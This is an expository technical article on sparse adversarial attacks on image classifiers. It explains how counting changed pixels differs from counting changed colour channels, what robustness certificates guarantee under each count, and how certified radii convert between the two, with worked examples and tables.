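# Pixel budgets and channel budgets in sparse adversarial attacks on images, and what a robustness certificate guarantees under each

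## Images, sparse attacks and certificates

A sparse adversarial attack changes a few places in an image, by any amount, so that an image classifier returns a wrong label. The classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns one label to each image. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one classifier and one image, no change within a stated limit alters the label. Both definitions depend on what counts as a place, which in a colour image can be either a pixel or a single colour channel of a pixel.

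### Pixels and channel values

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In the common RGB format, each pixel has three numbers, called channel values, for red, green and blue, so an image with N pixels has 3N channel values. Image files usually store a channel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, write the possible colours of one pixel as {0, 1, …, 255}³. This set contains about 16.8 million colours, compared with 256 possible settings for a single channel value.

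Most experiments on sparse attacks use three collections of images.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Pixels | Channel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs in 10 classes | 32 × 32, RGB | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | photographs in 1,000 classes | 224 × 224, RGB | 50,176 | 150,528 |

The ImageNet image size comes from preprocessing. The standard recipe in PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation shrinks each photograph and keeps the central 224-by-224 square. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, specifies a single grey level per pixel, so the pixel and channel counts are the same for MNIST, and an MNIST result holds under either budget.

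The terms for positions and colour values vary between sources and can mislead. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes a file in which each image takes up 3,072 bytes (1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue), and labels that block "3072 x pixel". A reader who takes the label literally will think the image has three times as many pixels as it does. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, call a position an "entry" and a single colour value a "channel". Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, call that value a "feature".

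### Adversarial examples and the l0 count

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model makes an error on it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to two independent findings. Biggio and colleagues showed how to evade a trained classifier by solving a minimisation problem, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the name. Much of the later work limits the size of the alteration, for example by letting the attacker change every channel value in the image, but each only slightly.

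Sparse attacks reverse this restriction. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) allows the attacker to change only one pixel. Its evolutionary search represents each candidate change as five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The search found a successful change for 68.36% of the test images in the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 and for 16.04% of ImageNet test images. These rates depend a good deal on the setting. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports success rates of 22.60% to 35.20% for the same method on three networks with the original CIFAR-10 data, under tighter attack conditions.

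An undefended network loses almost all its accuracy when the attacker can change a few more pixels. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 6.0% when the attacker could change 5 of the 1,024 pixels, and to 0.1% with 10 pixels. A standard ImageNet network's accuracy fell to 3.3% with 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image.

All these attacks use the l0 count (also written ℓ0 or L0), which is the number of units at which two images differ. A unit is either a pixel or a channel value, depending on the convention. Each unit that differs adds one to the count, so changing a red value from 120 to 121 counts as much as changing it from 0 to 255. An l0 limit therefore bounds how many units change, but each of those units can take any value in the legal range.

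Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, point out that a sparse attacker can move any image to the edge of the space of legal images by setting one value to its maximum. Their earlier theory, for attacks of limited Euclidean size, assumed that altered images stay away from that edge, so they had to build a different theory for the sparse case.

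### The two budgets on a two-pixel image

Let x be the original image and x′ the altered one. Let x(i) be the three channel values of pixel i, and x(i, c) its value in channel c. Pixel i differs between the two images, x′(i) ≠ x(i), if at least one of its three values differs.

- Under a **pixel budget** of k, the attacker may produce any legal image x′ with |{ i : x′(i) ≠ x(i) }| ≤ k. All three channels of each chosen pixel are free.
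- Under a **channel budget** of m, the attacker may produce any legal image x′ with |{ (i, c) : x′(i, c) ≠ x(i, c) }| ≤ m. The m channel values may lie anywhere in the image.

The threat model is the set of images that the attacker may produce. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the pixel-budget version this way for images with any number of channels.

Take an image of two pixels. The left one is red, (200, 30, 30), and the right one is blue, (20, 20, 220), so there are six channel values in all. With a pixel budget of 1 the attacker picks the left or the right pixel and then changes any of these on it:

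- red alone, green alone or blue alone;
- red and green, red and blue, or green and blue;
- all three.

A pixel budget of 1 therefore allows seven patterns of change per pixel, or fourteen in total. A channel budget of 1 allows six, because the attacker can change only the red, green or blue channel of either the left or the right pixel. Both budgets also allow the attacker to change nothing.

| New left pixel | New right pixel | Pixel count | Channel count | Pixel budget of 1 | Channel budget of 1 |
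|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 30, 30) | unchanged | 1 | 1 | allowed | allowed |
| (0, 255, 30) | unchanged | 1 | 2 | allowed | forbidden |
| (0, 255, 255) | unchanged | 1 | 3 | allowed | forbidden |
| (0, 30, 30) | (255, 20, 220) | 2 | 2 | forbidden | forbidden |

Geometrically, the six channel values are the image's coordinates in a six-dimensional space. A pixel budget of 1 lets the attacker move the image anywhere within two three-dimensional boxes that meet at that point, while a channel budget of 1 allows movement only along six line segments through it.

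A pixel budget of 1 permits far more altered images than a channel budget of 1. If every value is a whole number from 0 to 255, the tiny image has 2 × (256³ − 1), or about 33.6 million, altered versions under the pixel budget and 6 × 255 = 1,530 under the channel budget. For a CIFAR-10 image, the counts are about 17.2 billion and 783,360. Converting a guarantee under one budget into a guarantee under the other takes a separate calculation.

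### A failed attack and a proof

A computer could run a classifier on all 783,360 single-channel changes of a CIFAR-10 image to see whether it mislabels any of them. This quickly becomes impractical with larger budgets. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible choices of 5 pixel positions, not counting the choice of grey levels. Attack programs therefore test only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. If one finds a mislabelled image, that proves the classifier is not robust within that budget, and anyone can check the result by running the classifier on the image. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed them.

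*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows how badly an attack's search can fail on a CIFAR-10 network trained on sparse adversarial examples. The attacks could change up to 20 pixels. Five of them followed the network's gradient, which indicates how the output responds to small changes in the input, and left between 73.5% and 78.4% of the test images correctly classified. Sparse-RS, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, left 35.2%. The gradient on this network was actively misleading, so the five attacks failed together, and their agreement was not evidence of robustness. The strongest single attack left 34.8% but missed some images that others broke. Pooling it with Sparse-RS and two of the gradient attacks lowered the figure to 31.9%.

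For a classifier f, an image x and a budget, a certificate guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ the budget permits, including those that no existing attack would find. The certified radius of x is the largest budget for which the certificate holds, measured in pixels or in channel values.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of pixels that must change to alter an image's classification, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified their 2019 classifier against changes to 8 pixels at the median, while the attack they tried needed 31 pixels at the median, on a subset of 275 images. The smallest number of changes that would alter the classification of a typical digit lies between these figures. Neither a missing certificate nor a failed attack shows whether an image is robust.

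A valid certificate guarantees that the classifier's prediction will stay the same throughout the budget, even if that prediction is wrong, such as labeling a cat as a dog. Brau and colleagues also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network may be hard to fool without there being a way to prove it, while a simple linear classifier has a radius that can be calculated exactly but may be tiny.

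### Routes to a certificate

Researchers have three main ways of obtaining certificates against sparse attacks.

When the input is randomised, a network called the base classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the image, and a smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. One version, called ablation, hides all but a random selection of pixels or channel values in each copy, so most copies omit the few that an attacker changed.

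A voting defense divides the image into non-overlapping groups of pixels and classifies each group separately, so changing one pixel can change at most one vote.

A program called a verifier takes the weights of an ordinary trained network and computes whether any image within the budget could give another class a higher score than the predicted one.

### Certainty and confidence

Randomised certificates usually hold with a stated confidence, because nobody can run the base classifier on every possible random copy. The proof depends on the share of all copies that would receive the winning label, and a sample gives only an estimate of that share. Even if all 10,000 sampled copies receive the same label, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 99.97% of all copies would. In their 2019 experiments, Levine and Feizi drew 1,000 copies to identify the winning label and another 10,000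 to find a lower bound on its share, with an error rate α of 0.05.

The 5% is the maximum chance that the random draw gives a bound that is too high, not the share of attacks that succeed. Every attack within the budget fails against the smoothed classifier if the bound is valid, but the certificate may be wrong if the bound is too high. Across 10,000 test images, a 5% error rate allows up to 500 invalid bounds on average, though not every invalid bound produces a false certificate. The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which averages over all copies. In use, a program must estimate that classifier's answer from a fresh sample, with its own error rate, and it may abstain when the leading classes are too close.

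Deterministic certificates have no sampling error. Verifiers produce them, and so do voting schemes with a small, fixed number of parts, because a computer can count all the votes. These certificates still depend on correct software. For example, the guarantee that Deng and colleagues prove for their verifier assumes that its optimisation solver is sound.

*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on deterministic certificates, puts the false-certificate rate of existing randomised methods below 0.1% and argues that even this is too high where security is critical. Lowering the rate takes more samples, and these methods already run the network thousands to tens of thousands of times per image. The rate matters less when comparing published averages. When Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications with 100,000 copies and an error rate of 0.001, the median radii did not change.

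### From single images to a test set

Two statistics summarise the certificates over a set of test images. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate covering at least that budget. The median certified radius is the largest budget at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. Both statistics include misclassified images in the total.

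Suppose a test set has five images, and the certificates count pixels.

| Image | Label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | none |
| B | wrong | none |
| C | correct | 1 pixel |
| D | correct | 2 pixels |
| E | correct | 3 pixels |

Certified accuracy at a budget of 0 is the ordinary accuracy, 60%. It is still 60% at 1 pixel, then falls to 40% at 2 pixels and 20% at 3, so the median certified radius is 1 pixel. Leaving out images A and B would raise the median to 2. The effect can be as large on real data. One of the 2019 ImageNet classifiers has a median of 16 pixels over all test images and 33 over the 61% that it labels correctly. A classifier that is right on fewer than half of the images has no median radius. If the same five certificates counted channel values, the percentages would not change and the median would be 1 channel value, which does not guarantee that a prediction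 stays the same when an attacker repaints a whole pixel.

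## Choosing what the budget counts

Pixel counting and channel counting both come from attack papers published within a year of each other, before anyone had certified a network against sparse changes. The right count for a given use depends on what the attacker can change and how the image was recorded.

### Where the two counts come from

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which treats an input as a list of numbers called features. At each step, it computes how every class score would respond to a small change in each feature, then changes the pair of features that best promotes the attacker's chosen wrong label. It stops when the label flips or when it has altered a set share of the features. The experiments used MNIST, where each feature is the grey level of one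 pixel, so the paper could use "pixel" and "feature" interchangeably. The attack altered 4.02% of the features on average, or about 32 of 784.

A pixel is one feature in a greyscale image but three in a colour image. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) tested a defence against the same attack on MNIST, which is greyscale, and CIFAR-10, which is colour. It limited the attack to 112 altered features on both, on the grounds that people or anomaly detectors would notice anything larger. On MNIST, 112 features are a seventh of the image. On CIFAR-10, they are 3.6% of the 3,072 channel values. Those 112 values could be all three channels of 37 pixels plus one more value, or one channel in each of 112 pixels, and a viewer might well notice one of these changes but not the other.

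Carlini and Wagner (2016) explicitly chose to count pixels in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their main text defines the l0 distance as the number of coordinates that differ. They also write an N-pixel RGB image as a list of 3N coordinates, so that definition would count channel values. In a footnote, however, they adopt the pixel count, because they do not consider it meaningful to measure distance for an attacker who can "change one color plane but not another". JSMA counts each colour separately, and they write that "we do not believe this is a meaningful threat model", though they used both counts when comparing their attack with JSMA.

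This is a judgement about attackers, and Carlini and Wagner offer no experiment or example to support it. It also describes the channel budget loosely, since under that budget an attacker can change values in any colour channel, and each changed value counts separately. The disagreement is over whether an attacker who has changed one colour of a pixel can change the other two without using more of the budget.

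Later work on images mostly followed Carlini and Wagner in counting pixels. In their 2019 paper on ablation, Levine and Feizi compared the two conventions and adopted the pixel count. Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also counts pixels in its distance formula for colour images.

### What an attacker or a fault can reach

Croce and Hein treat the pixel budget as a test of how a model copes with failed pixels or with large local changes to an object, such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. A sticker replaces all the light coming from the spot it covers, so it changes red, green and blue together. A program with write access to the image just before classification can also change all three. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists work on physical one-pixel attacks against traffic signs. Printed colours under real lighting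 cannot take every value the budget allows, so a pixel certificate is conservative for physical attacks, but still valid.

Another advantage of counting pixels, which Carlini and Wagner do not mention, is that the count does not depend on how the colours are encoded. Video and JPEG files usually store a brightness value and two colour-difference values instead of red, green and blue. Lowering only the red of a pixel generally changes all three of these values, so the channel count goes from 1 to 3 while the pixel count stays at 1. A channel budget therefore has a definite meaning only for a fixed colour format.

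Some damage does affect single values. Corrupting one byte of an uncompressed image file changes one colour at one pixel. The CIFAR-10 file stores each colour in its own block, so a run of bad bytes there damages one colour at many neighbouring pixels. A dead sensor site in a camera can affect several values, because most colour cameras record only one colour at each site and estimate the other two from nearby sites. With the simplest estimation method, one dead red site can alter the red value at its own position and at the eight around it.

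| Event | What changes in an RGB image | Pixel count | Channel count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program repaints one pixel | all colours at one position | 1 | 3 |
| One byte of an uncompressed file is wrong | one colour at one position | 1 | 1 |
| One red sensor site is dead | red at up to nine positions | 9 | 9 |
| A sticker covers 5 × 5 pixels | all colours at 25 positions | 25 | 75 |
| A CIFAR-10 image loses its red plane | red at every position | 1,024 | 1,024 |

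The dead sensor site changes 9 pixels and 9 channel values, but a pixel budget of 9 also lets the attacker change 18 green and blue values that the fault never touches. A classifier might withstand every change to 9 channel values and still fail against an attack that changes all three channels of 9 pixels, so a defender worried only about such faults certifies fewer images by counting pixels. A defender worried about the fault in the last row needs to count colour planes, because that fault exceeds any realistic pixel or channel budget.

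### Many bands and unrelated columns

The case for counting channels is stronger when each pixel has more of them. A satellite image may have 13 bands, each recorded through its own filter and often by its own detectors. A certificate for a pixel budget of 1 then has to hold even if an attacker changes all 13 values at one pixel. If the realistic danger is a bad reading in one band, the certificate has to allow for changes to 12 more values than necessary.

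Tables of data have no pixels, so the budget counts altered columns, or features. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this l0 count suits tables especially well because their columns differ in type and scale. A limit on the total size of a change would have to add degrees to kilometres. In their example, each sensor in a network supplies one feature. An attacker who takes over one sensor controls one number in every record, including the training records, so up to 100% of the training examples may be corrupt while the feature count is still 1. Their certificates cover changes at training time and test time together, and a feature altered at both times counts once.

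Hammoudeh and Lowd also choose the unit to suit the data, reporting a median of 13 pixels for CIFAR-10 but 4 features for a weather dataset and 3 for Ames, another tabular dataset. Both units are cases of a more general rule, which is to divide the input's numbers into groups that an attacker gains or loses together and count the groups. A group can be the three colour values of a pixel, a single value, or everything that one sensor produces.

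### Limits on visibility

Neither budget limits how much a value can change, so sparse attacks tend to leave bright specks. In an example by Croce and Hein, an attack that changed 0.04% of an ImageNet picture's pixels was easy to see. Another attack, which also limited the change to each pixel, altered 2.7% of the pixels and was not easy to see.

The simplest such limit lets every channel value move by at most a fixed amount δ. Croce and Hein found that this still leaves visible marks in areas of even colour, such as sky, and proposed a limit that adapts to the picture. For each channel value, they take the standard deviation of that value and its two horizontal neighbours, then do the same vertically. The square root of the smaller result is σ(i, c). The attacker may then set

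x′(i, c) = (1 + λᵢ σ(i, c)) · x(i, c), with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ,

as long as the result is a legal colour. The constant κ fixes the overall strength. Suppose a red value is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, the smaller standard deviation is 0.04 and κ is 0.4. Then σ is 0.2, and the red value can move only between 0.46 and 0.54. In a flat area, or along a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge, σ is 0 and the pixel cannot change. The attacker also has just one number, λᵢ, to choose per pixel, so the three colours move together and the pixel changes in brightness more than in hue. Geometrically, the three-dimensional box of colours open to a pixel-budget attacker shrinks to a line segment.

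An ordinary attacker with a pixel budget of k can make every image that a visibility-limited attacker can make with k pixels, so a certificate for k pixels covers both. But people usually allow visibility-limited attacks many more pixels, and then each attacker can make images that the other can't. Croce and Hein trained CIFAR-10 networks against each kind of attack and measured their accuracy under attack on 500 images. The figures below are for the strongest attack they tried in each column.

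| Training | 10 pixels, any colour | 100 pixels, visibility limit |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| against unrestricted pixel changes | 46.0% | 34.6% |
| against visibility-limited changes | 5.6% | 62.8% |

Training against hidden changes left the network with almost no robustness to attacks that could recolour ten pixels freely, while training against free recolouring slightly improved its robustness to hidden changes.

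In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) replace the strict count with a measure of how strongly an attack concentrates its changes in a few places. They argue that tiny changes are invisible and should not count in full. This measure suits a study of what people notice, but it is a poor basis for a sparse certificate because a classifier may react to changes that a person cannot see.

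### Limits on both counts

A defender can also limit pixels and channel values at once, for example to model an attacker who can reach k pixels but change only m channel values in total. The allowed images satisfy both budgets, so a certificate for either budget alone covers this attacker. The double limit differs from a single one only when m lies between k and 3k. If m is at most k, the channel limit already keeps the attacker to k pixels, and if m is at least 3k, the attacker can change all three channels of every reachable pixel.

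In the two-pixel image from the previous section, a pixel budget of 1 allows 14 patterns of change and a channel budget of 2 allows 21. Twelve patterns satisfy both budgets: the six that change a single value and the six that change two values in the same pixel.

### Patches and frames

A patch attack may recolour any pixels inside one square block. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, use it to model physical attacks such as a sticker on a stop sign. A b × b patch attack is a sparse attack on up to b² pixels that must all lie in the same block. Every 5 × 5 patch attack therefore fits within a pixel budget of 25, and within a channel budget of 75 for an RGB image. But an attack with a pixel budget of only 2 can alter two pixels in opposite corners of a photograph, and no small patch covers both.

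Restricting the attacker to a patch makes the defender's task far easier. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas there are about 9 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 25 arbitrary pixels. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against every 5 × 5 patch, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 83.8%. Their earlier sparse defence, which treats each patch as 25 arbitrary pixels, did much worse against the same patches. The new defence gives the base classifier a connected strip or block of the image, which is less likely to touch a patch than the same number of scattered pixels. In their example of an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, and a 2 × 2 block does so 25% of the time.

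On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images against patches of 42 × 42 pixels, or 1,764 pixels in total. Their method for sparse attacks certified a median of only 16 pixels. The larger number does not make the patch guarantee stronger, because that guarantee holds only when all the altered pixels lie within one such square.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tests a third shape of attack, a frame around the edge of the image. A frame two pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image contains 1,776 pixels, all in known positions. It fits within a pixel budget of 1,776, but a defender who knew that every attack would be a frame could crop it out.

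### What recent work counts

Recent attack and verification papers mostly measure the budget in pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* names sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attack runs with a pixel budget, as the current standard for evaluation. *USAD* (2026), which tests a detector of adversarial images, uses sparse budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 perturbed pixels. The verifier by Deng and colleagues also counts pixels.

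Channel counting is still used, often without any argument for it. Subtracting one RGB image from another and counting the non-zero entries gives the channel count unless the code first groups the colours. *σ-zero* (2024), an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, defines the l0 norm as the number of non-zero components. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) describes sparse attacks as limiting the number of modified coordinates, which in a plain list of image values are channel values. Duhme and colleagues refer to changing a small number of pixels, but their l0 formula counts non-zero entries, and their experiments use RGB images. Some software lets users choose the unit. The Carlini–Wagner l0 attack in a Johns Hopkins toolkit, documented by Villalba (2020) in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, has an "indep_channels"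 option that is off by default, so two people running the same named attack could report different units.

### Questions to answer before fixing a budget

- At what stage does the attacker touch the data? Shrinking a photograph to 224 × 224 blends neighbouring pixels, so one altered pixel in the original can affect several in the classifier's input. A certificate counts changes at the input it was computed for, and a budget set for the original file has to allow for this spread.
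- What does one successful intrusion give the attacker? If it is a position in the picture, count pixels. If it is one stored number or one reading from one band, count channel values. If it is a whole sensor, count sensors.
- Could the attacker also alter the training data? The certificates described in the previous section take the trained classifier as given and promise nothing if someone tampered with its training.
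- Is there a firm reason to believe in a limit on shape or visibility? An attacker who knows that a defence assumes a square sticker can use two small ones.
- How does the number scale with the image? Doubling the width and height of a photograph turns a 25-pixel sticker into a 100-pixel one, while a single corrupted byte remains one channel value.
- What if the attacker is unknown? For the same number, the pixel budget is the safer choice, because k pixels include every possible change to k channel values. On RGB images this frees at most three times as many values as the channel budget does, but on a 13-band image it frees up to 13 times as many, and there may be few images left that anyone can certify.

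## Converting a guarantee from one budget to the other

A certificate may be stated in pixels when the attacker of concern changes individual channel values, or the reverse. Simple arithmetic converts one guarantee into the other, usually with some loss. Derivations below without a named source are original and use only the definitions of the two budgets.

### What each budget contains

Let P be the number of pixels at which an altered RGB image differs from the original, and H the number of channel values at which it differs. Each differing pixel adds one, two or three to H, and every other pixel adds nothing. Therefore

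P ≤ H ≤ 3P.

An image with at most k changed channel values has H ≤ k, so P ≤ k as well. An image with at most k changed pixels has H ≤ 3k. Writing Ch(k) and Px(k) for the sets of images that a channel budget and a pixel budget of k permit,

Ch(k) ⊆ Px(k) ⊆ Ch(3k).

The pixel guarantee is therefore stronger than the channel guarantee when both budgets are the same number. A certificate for 5 pixels covers every image that a certificate for 5 channel values covers, and also every image in which 6 to 15 values differ within 5 or fewer pixels.

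The signal processing paper *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) divides a list of numbers into blocks and calls the list block k-sparse if at most k blocks contain a non-zero entry. The difference between an altered image and the original is such a list, with the three colour values of each pixel forming a block. A pixel budget of k permits differences that are block k-sparse, while a channel budget of k permits differences with at most k non-zero entries in total. The two budgets permit the same differences when every block has one entry, as in a greyscale image.

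### Rules for certificates

The containments give two conversion rules.

- A certified radius of r pixels guarantees at least **r channel values**, because r channel values lie in at most r pixels.
- A certified radius of m channel values guarantees at least **⌊m/3⌋ pixels**, where the brackets mean rounding down. Repainting ⌊m/3⌋ pixels changes at most m channel values.

Levine and Feizi (2019) use the pixel-to-channel rule in passing when they remark that robustness to changes in all channels of 16 pixels includes, "in the limiting case, one channel in 16 pixels".

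A pixel radius converts to the same number of channel values, not three times as many. A certificate for 2 pixels covers changes to six channel values only if they are confined to two pixels. An attacker with a channel budget of 6 can spread the changes over six pixels, which the certificate does not cover. Converting back and forth also loses information. A radius of 7 channel values becomes 2 pixels, and 2 pixels become only 2 channel values, so it is better to keep the original figure.

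Conversion doesn't require running the classifier again, and it leaves the confidence level unchanged. If a certificate holds with 95% confidence for a set of images, it holds with at least that confidence for any subset. The rules also apply to summary statistics such as the median certified radius. If at least half of the test images have correct labels and certificates for 7 channel values, those images also have certificates for 2 pixels, so the median certified radius is at least 2 pixels.

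A certificate computed directly for the budget of interest will often be better than a converted one. Levine and Feizi's 2022 paper on fractional threat models provides a precedent. These models measure an attack by raising the size of each change to a power p between 0 and 1 and adding up the results. The paper compared classifiers built for these distances with older classifiers whose certificates limit the sum of the sizes of the changes, using inequalities to convert the older certificates. For p = 1/2 and a radius of 10 on CIFAR-10, the best converted result certified 42.69% of test images and the best direct result 56.74%. For p = 1/3 and a radius of 720, the figures were 6.07% and 20.84%. Conversion loss accounts for only part of these gaps, because the networks also differed and the new ones were more accurate on unaltered images.

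### The true radii of one classifier

A certified radius is only a lower bound on a classifier's robustness. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) calls a certified radius sound if the prediction is constant within it, and complete if the radius could not be any larger. It treats completeness as optional. The paper also distinguishes the true radius, which is both sound and complete, from the radius that a program computes, which may be unsound. Converting an unsound radius from one budget to the other does not make it sound.

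Fix one classifier and one image. Let r_px be the true radius in pixels and r_ch the true radius in channel values. Then

r_px ≤ r_ch ≤ 3·r_px + 2.

The lower bound follows from the pixel-to-channel rule. For the upper bound, suppose some altered image gets a different label. Since r_px is the largest safe pixel budget, some attack that changes r_px + 1 pixels succeeds. That attack changes at most 3(r_px + 1) = 3·r_px + 3 channel values, so the largest safe channel budget is at most one less, 3·r_px + 2. If no altered image gets a different label, the pixel radius is N and the channel radius is 3N, so the inequality still holds.

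Two toy classifiers show that neither end can be improved. Each compares its input with a fixed image x and returns the original label unless a condition is met.

- **Any colour counts.** The label flips when at least r + 1 pixels differ from x in any way. Changing r pixels is never enough, so r_px = r. An attacker can flip the label by changing one red value in each of r + 1 pixels, so r_ch = r too.
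- **All three colours must change.** The label flips when at least r + 1 pixels differ from x in red, green and blue. Again r_px = r. But 3r + 2 channel values can fill at most r whole pixels, with two values left over, so an attacker needs 3r + 3 and r_ch = 3r + 2.

With r = 2, both classifiers withstand any change to 2 pixels, but one withstands changes to only 2 channel values and the other withstands changes to 8. Every whole number in between is also possible, because for any whole number s from r to 3r + 2, a classifier that changes its prediction exactly when at least r + 1 pixels and at least s + 1 channel values have changed has a pixel radius of r and a channel radius of s.

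A less contrived example is a classifier that takes a majority vote of three networks, each of which receives one colour channel. Suppose each network switches to the same wrong label once r + 1 of its input values change. The attacker has to change the output of two networks, which takes 2(r + 1) channel values but only r + 1 pixels, because the attacker can change both colours at the same pixels. The true radii are therefore r pixels and 2r + 1 channel values.

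Most classifiers respond to how much a value changes and where, so their ratio depends on the image. A linear classifier, which multiplies each channel value by a weight and adds up the results, is simple enough to work through. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that the worst attack on a linear score under a pixel budget picks the pixels with the largest possible effects, where a pixel's effect is the sum over its channels. Suppose the predicted class leads its only rival by 10 points, and the attacker can reduce the lead by these amounts:

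| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Whole pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| all others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a channel budget, changing the two channel values with the largest effects removes 8 points and changing the top three removes 11, so the true radius is 2 channel values. Under a pixel budget, changing pixel A removes 9 points and changing both A and B removes 15, so the true radius is 1 pixel. Converting the channel radius gives ⌊2/3⌋ = 0 pixels, and converting the pixel radius gives 1 channel value. Both converted radii are valid, but each is one less than the true radius for its budget.

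### Conversion table for RGB images

The guarantee columns apply to any certificate. The range columns apply only when the starting number is the true radius, because an ordinary certificate puts no upper limit on robustness.

| Radius n | n pixels guarantee (channel values) | If n pixels is exact, true channel radius | n channel values guarantee (pixels) | If n channel values is exact, true pixel radius |
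|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1–5 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2–8 | 0 | 0–2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3–11 | 1 | 1–3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4–14 | 1 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5–17 | 1 | 1–5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6–20 | 2 | 2–6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7–23 | 2 | 2–7 |
| 8 | 8 | 8–26 | 2 | 2–8 |
| 9 | 9 | 9–29 | 3 | 3–9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10–32 | 3 | 3–10 |
| 11 | 11 | 11–35 | 3 | 3–11 |
| 12 | 12 | 12–38 | 4 | 4–12 |

A radius of 1 or 2 channel values guarantees nothing in pixels, and each pixel of guarantee takes three channel values.

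### More choices but fewer images

Every image that a channel budget of 3 permits is also available under a pixel budget of 3, so the channel budget is no harder to defend against. This is true even though a CIFAR-10 image has 4,827,120,640 choices of three channel values, about 27 times as many as its 178,433,024 choices of three pixels.

This is because an attacker who chooses three pixels can change nine numbers, while one who chooses three channel values can change only three. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe the set of images within a pixel budget of t as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of t pixels. Each piece's dimension is t times the number of channels per pixel, so the pieces for three pixels of a CIFAR-10 image are nine-dimensional. The pieces for three channel values are three-dimensional, and each lies inside at least one of the nine-dimensional pieces.

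The factor of 27 comes from picking one of three colours at each of three pixels. These picks make up 4,817,691,648 of the channel choices. In the other 9,428,992, at least two of the chosen values belong to the same pixel.

*Subspace Recovery from Structured Union of Subspaces* (2013) has the same count in general form. With L blocks of d numbers each, there are C(L, k) ways to choose k blocks, where C(L, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from L, and each choice frees k·d numbers. A fair comparison holds the count of free numbers equal. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) notes that a structural constraint can only reduce the number of allowed choices of a given size, and here the reduction is enormous:

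| CIFAR-10 | 3 pixels | 3 channel values | 9 channel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of position | 178,433,024 | 4,827,120,640 | about 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Numbers freed by each choice | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Images with exactly that many units changed | about 8.4 × 10²⁹ | about 8.0 × 10¹⁶ | about 3.0 × 10⁴⁷ |

The last row assumes whole-number channel values from 0 to 255. An attacker who can change three pixels can produce about ten trillion times as many images as one who can change three channel values, but far fewer than one who can change nine channel values. The containments require this order.

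The number of choices does matter for a program that checks them one by one, an approach Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call infeasible for more than two pixels. A program that had checked every choice of three pixels would already have covered the 4.8 billion channel choices, so it would not need a separate pass over them.

### Limits on pixels and channel values together

A joint budget of k pixels and m channel values differs from a single limit only when m lies strictly between k and 3k. In that range an attacker can reach both limits with a single image, by changing m values spread over exactly k pixels. This makes the rules for certificates short:

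- a certificate for r pixels covers the joint budget exactly when r ≥ k;
- a certificate for s channel values covers it exactly when s ≥ m.

Take a joint budget of 4 pixels and 6 channel values.

| Certificate for the same classifier and image | Covers the joint budget? |
|---|---|
| 4 pixels | yes |
| 3 pixels | no |
| 6 channel values | yes |
| 5 channel values | no |
| both 3 pixels and 5 channel values | no |

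In the last row, two certificates that each fall slightly short do not make up for each other, because neither covers an attack that changes six values across four pixels.

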